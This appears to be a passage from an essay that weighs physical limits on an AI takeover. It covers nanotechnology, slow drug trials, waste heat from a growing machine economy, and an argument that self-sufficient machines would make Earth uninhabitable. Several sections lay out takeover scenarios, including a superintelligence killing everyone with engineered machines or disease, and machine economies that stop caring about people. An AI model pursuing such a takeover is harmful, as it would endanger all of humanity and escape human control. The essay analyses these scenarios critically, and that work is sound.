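Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers couldn't work. Many atoms take part in a chemical reaction at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them, and the fingers wouldn't all fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Smalley called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

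In a published exchange two years later, Drexler answered that his assemblers had no such fingers, and that ribosomes and enzymes already assemble molecules without them. Smalley replied that these work in water, which rules out products such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said that his machines would work without water, more like an ordinary factory. Smalley had indeed attacked a design Drexler hadn't proposed, but ribosomes aren't much evidence that machines can do this work without water. In a 2006 review, the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and called for experiments.

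Yudkowsky has used "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material, as an example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In 2023 a physicist who writes under the name titotal investigated the research behind the idea and found that it was largely theoretical and came mostly from a handful of people. Laboratory work had come nowhere near a working machine. A superintelligence could do some of the missing work by simulation, but exact calculations of how atoms interact quickly become unmanageable as the number of atoms grows. The superintelligence would probably still need a laboratory and many failed attempts.

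*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that Yudkowsky is mostly wrong about nanotechnology and the efficiency of the brain. He claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave designers a lot of room to improve on evolution. If living things are already close to some physical limits, artificial ones may not be able to outgrow them by much. That would make takeover scenarios that rely on machines that far outperform living things less plausible, though a virus can kill people without being near any physical limit.

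Machines made of protein now look more achievable than machines made of diamond. AI has become very useful for predicting protein structures and designing new proteins, and three pioneers of this work shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But a self-copying weapon made of protein and genes would be much like an engineered disease, which governments already have reasons to guard against, whether or not Drexler was right.

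### Waiting for cells and patients

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how long biological experiments can take. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with, and says it had a candidate drug by early 2021, after about 18 months. The first patient in the company's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

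So the whole process will have taken about ten years. If AI had found the drug instantly, patients would get it only about 18 months sooner. Better AI might also shorten the trials, for example by choosing suitable patients or predicting failures early. But doctors would still have to wait to see whether a slow disease gets worse.

This is strong evidence against the idea that superintelligence would quickly cure every disease, but weaker evidence against an AI takeover, because building industrial facilities such as steel mills doesn't require clinical trials. Binder argues that once companies had workable designs for robots and power plants, they could scale up production without further scientific discoveries.

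The delay from testing also protects patients, which an attacker wouldn't care about. Someone who wants to cause harm still has to find out whether a weapon works, but only defenders need regulators' approval and proof of long-term safety. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December. If AI sped up the design of both diseases and vaccines, testing would mainly hold up the vaccines.

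The slowness of experiments is therefore more reassuring about entirely new technologies, such as Cotra's partly biological machines, than about diseases. Developing these machines would probably take years of laboratory work, and people would have many chances to notice. Natural diseases can already spread between people.

### How much heat can the planet lose?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This hardly affects the global climate today, because humanity uses about 20 terawatts while Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. But six doublings would raise energy use to 1,280 terawatts, about 1% of the absorbed sunlight. That would take about 210 years at 2% annual growth, or 6 to 12 years if a machine economy doubled its energy use every year or two.

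A planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For small changes, this means that

percentage rise in temperature ≈ ¼ × percentage rise in heat

An extra 1% of heat would therefore raise Earth's average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin (15°C) by about 0.7°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the eventual warming would probably be closer to 2°C. This would add to any warming from greenhouse gases. Three more doublings would bring energy use to about 10,000 terawatts and the total warming from this heat to about 6°C, even without the effect of water vapour.

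Some risk researchers take growth on that scale seriously. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman imagines people capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, again roughly 10,000 terawatts. That is about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on about 100, so machines as efficient as biology could give everyone the equivalent of 50,000 brains or 10,000 human-sized robots. According to the interview's introduction, waste heat is the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around.

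Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so they heat the planet only through the extra sunlight they absorb. They add very little heat over dark ocean but more over pale desert. Suppose that desert sand absorbs 65% of the sunlight that reaches it, while a panel absorbs 90% and turns 20% of the incoming sunlight into electricity. For every 20 units of electricity, the planet absorbs an extra 25 units of heat. A nuclear plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would release 60 units of heat to produce the same amount.

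With solar power, the limit is space instead. If panels produce an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, generating 1,280 terawatts would take 32 million square kilometres of them, slightly more than the area of Africa. Shulman's 10,000 terawatts would take about half of Earth's surface, or a quarter if the panels were twice as efficient. Either way, farms and forests would lose much of their land or light.

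Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimates that growth would reach a thermodynamic limit about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence. Such estimates depend almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. Energy use would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in 16 years if it grew by 30% a year, or in 44 years if it grew by 10%.

Waste heat offers people little protection from a growing machine economy, even though it is the kind of physical limit that critics accuse risk researchers of ignoring. Chips routinely run at 80°C and don't need crops, so a machine economy could keep growing long after the planet had become too hot for people. Waste heat would limit growth early enough to protect people only if whoever controlled the machines wanted them to survive.

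Shulman expects the heat to push industry into space, where about two billion times as much energy is available. That could save the Earth if the machines' owners moved early, but owners who didn't care about people might find it cheaper to use up the Earth first.

### Would machines make the planet uninhabitable without meaning to?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines would eventually make Earth uninhabitable even if nobody wanted them to. They call their argument "substrate-needs convergence", where a substrate is the material that something is made of. In outline:

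1. Self-sufficient AI would have to keep making and replacing its own parts.
2. The parts and their software would vary, and whatever happened to last and spread best would become more common, as in evolution.
3. Machines last and spread best in conditions that are bad for people. Chip-making, for instance, uses very high temperatures and poisonous chemicals, while water and oxygen corrode metal.
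4. No control system could predict and correct all the effects of so many changing parts on their surroundings.
5. Therefore, the machines would gradually change the planet to suit themselves, and people would die out.

Unlike the standard argument about AI takeover, Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't depend on what goals an AI system has, so giving AI good goals wouldn't solve the problem they describe. They conclude that people should never build self-sufficient AI. If they are right, research on making AI share human values is badly incomplete, because it leaves out what machines need physically.

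The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution works on differences that pass from one generation to the next, and computers can copy designs almost perfectly. A standard 256-bit check has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of missing a random copying error. Landry and Ellen can reply that AI systems also change by learning, and that checking the code doesn't show how it affects a river. But a harmful change must enter the next generation's design before it can spread, and inspectors could look for it there.

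The step from imperfect control to extinction is harder to defend. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without predicting the weather. Keeping the air breathable and the climate tolerable is far more complicated, but it requires measuring the conditions people need and being able to shut down whatever is damaging them, not foreseeing every effect of every machine. The human body similarly destroys cells that multiply out of control. This defense often fails in the end, as cancer shows, but engineers could add independent safeguards that evolution never produced.

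Competition strengthens the argument. Suppose several countries own machine economies, and those that protect rivers and limit waste heat grow more slowly. The others will eventually own most of the machines, even if every robot is a perfect copy that does exactly what its owner wants. Controlling the whole planet's temperature would require an authority that all the countries obeyed. People already find it hard to agree on environmental limits, as the current decline of living systems shows, even though they can't live anywhere else.

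That conflict would become serious only after many doublings, and by then machines could probably manage without human labor. In the next few years, clumsy robots and slow laboratory work make an AI takeover harder. Biology therefore gives us less reason to expect a sudden takeover and more reason to worry about a world in which machines no longer need people.
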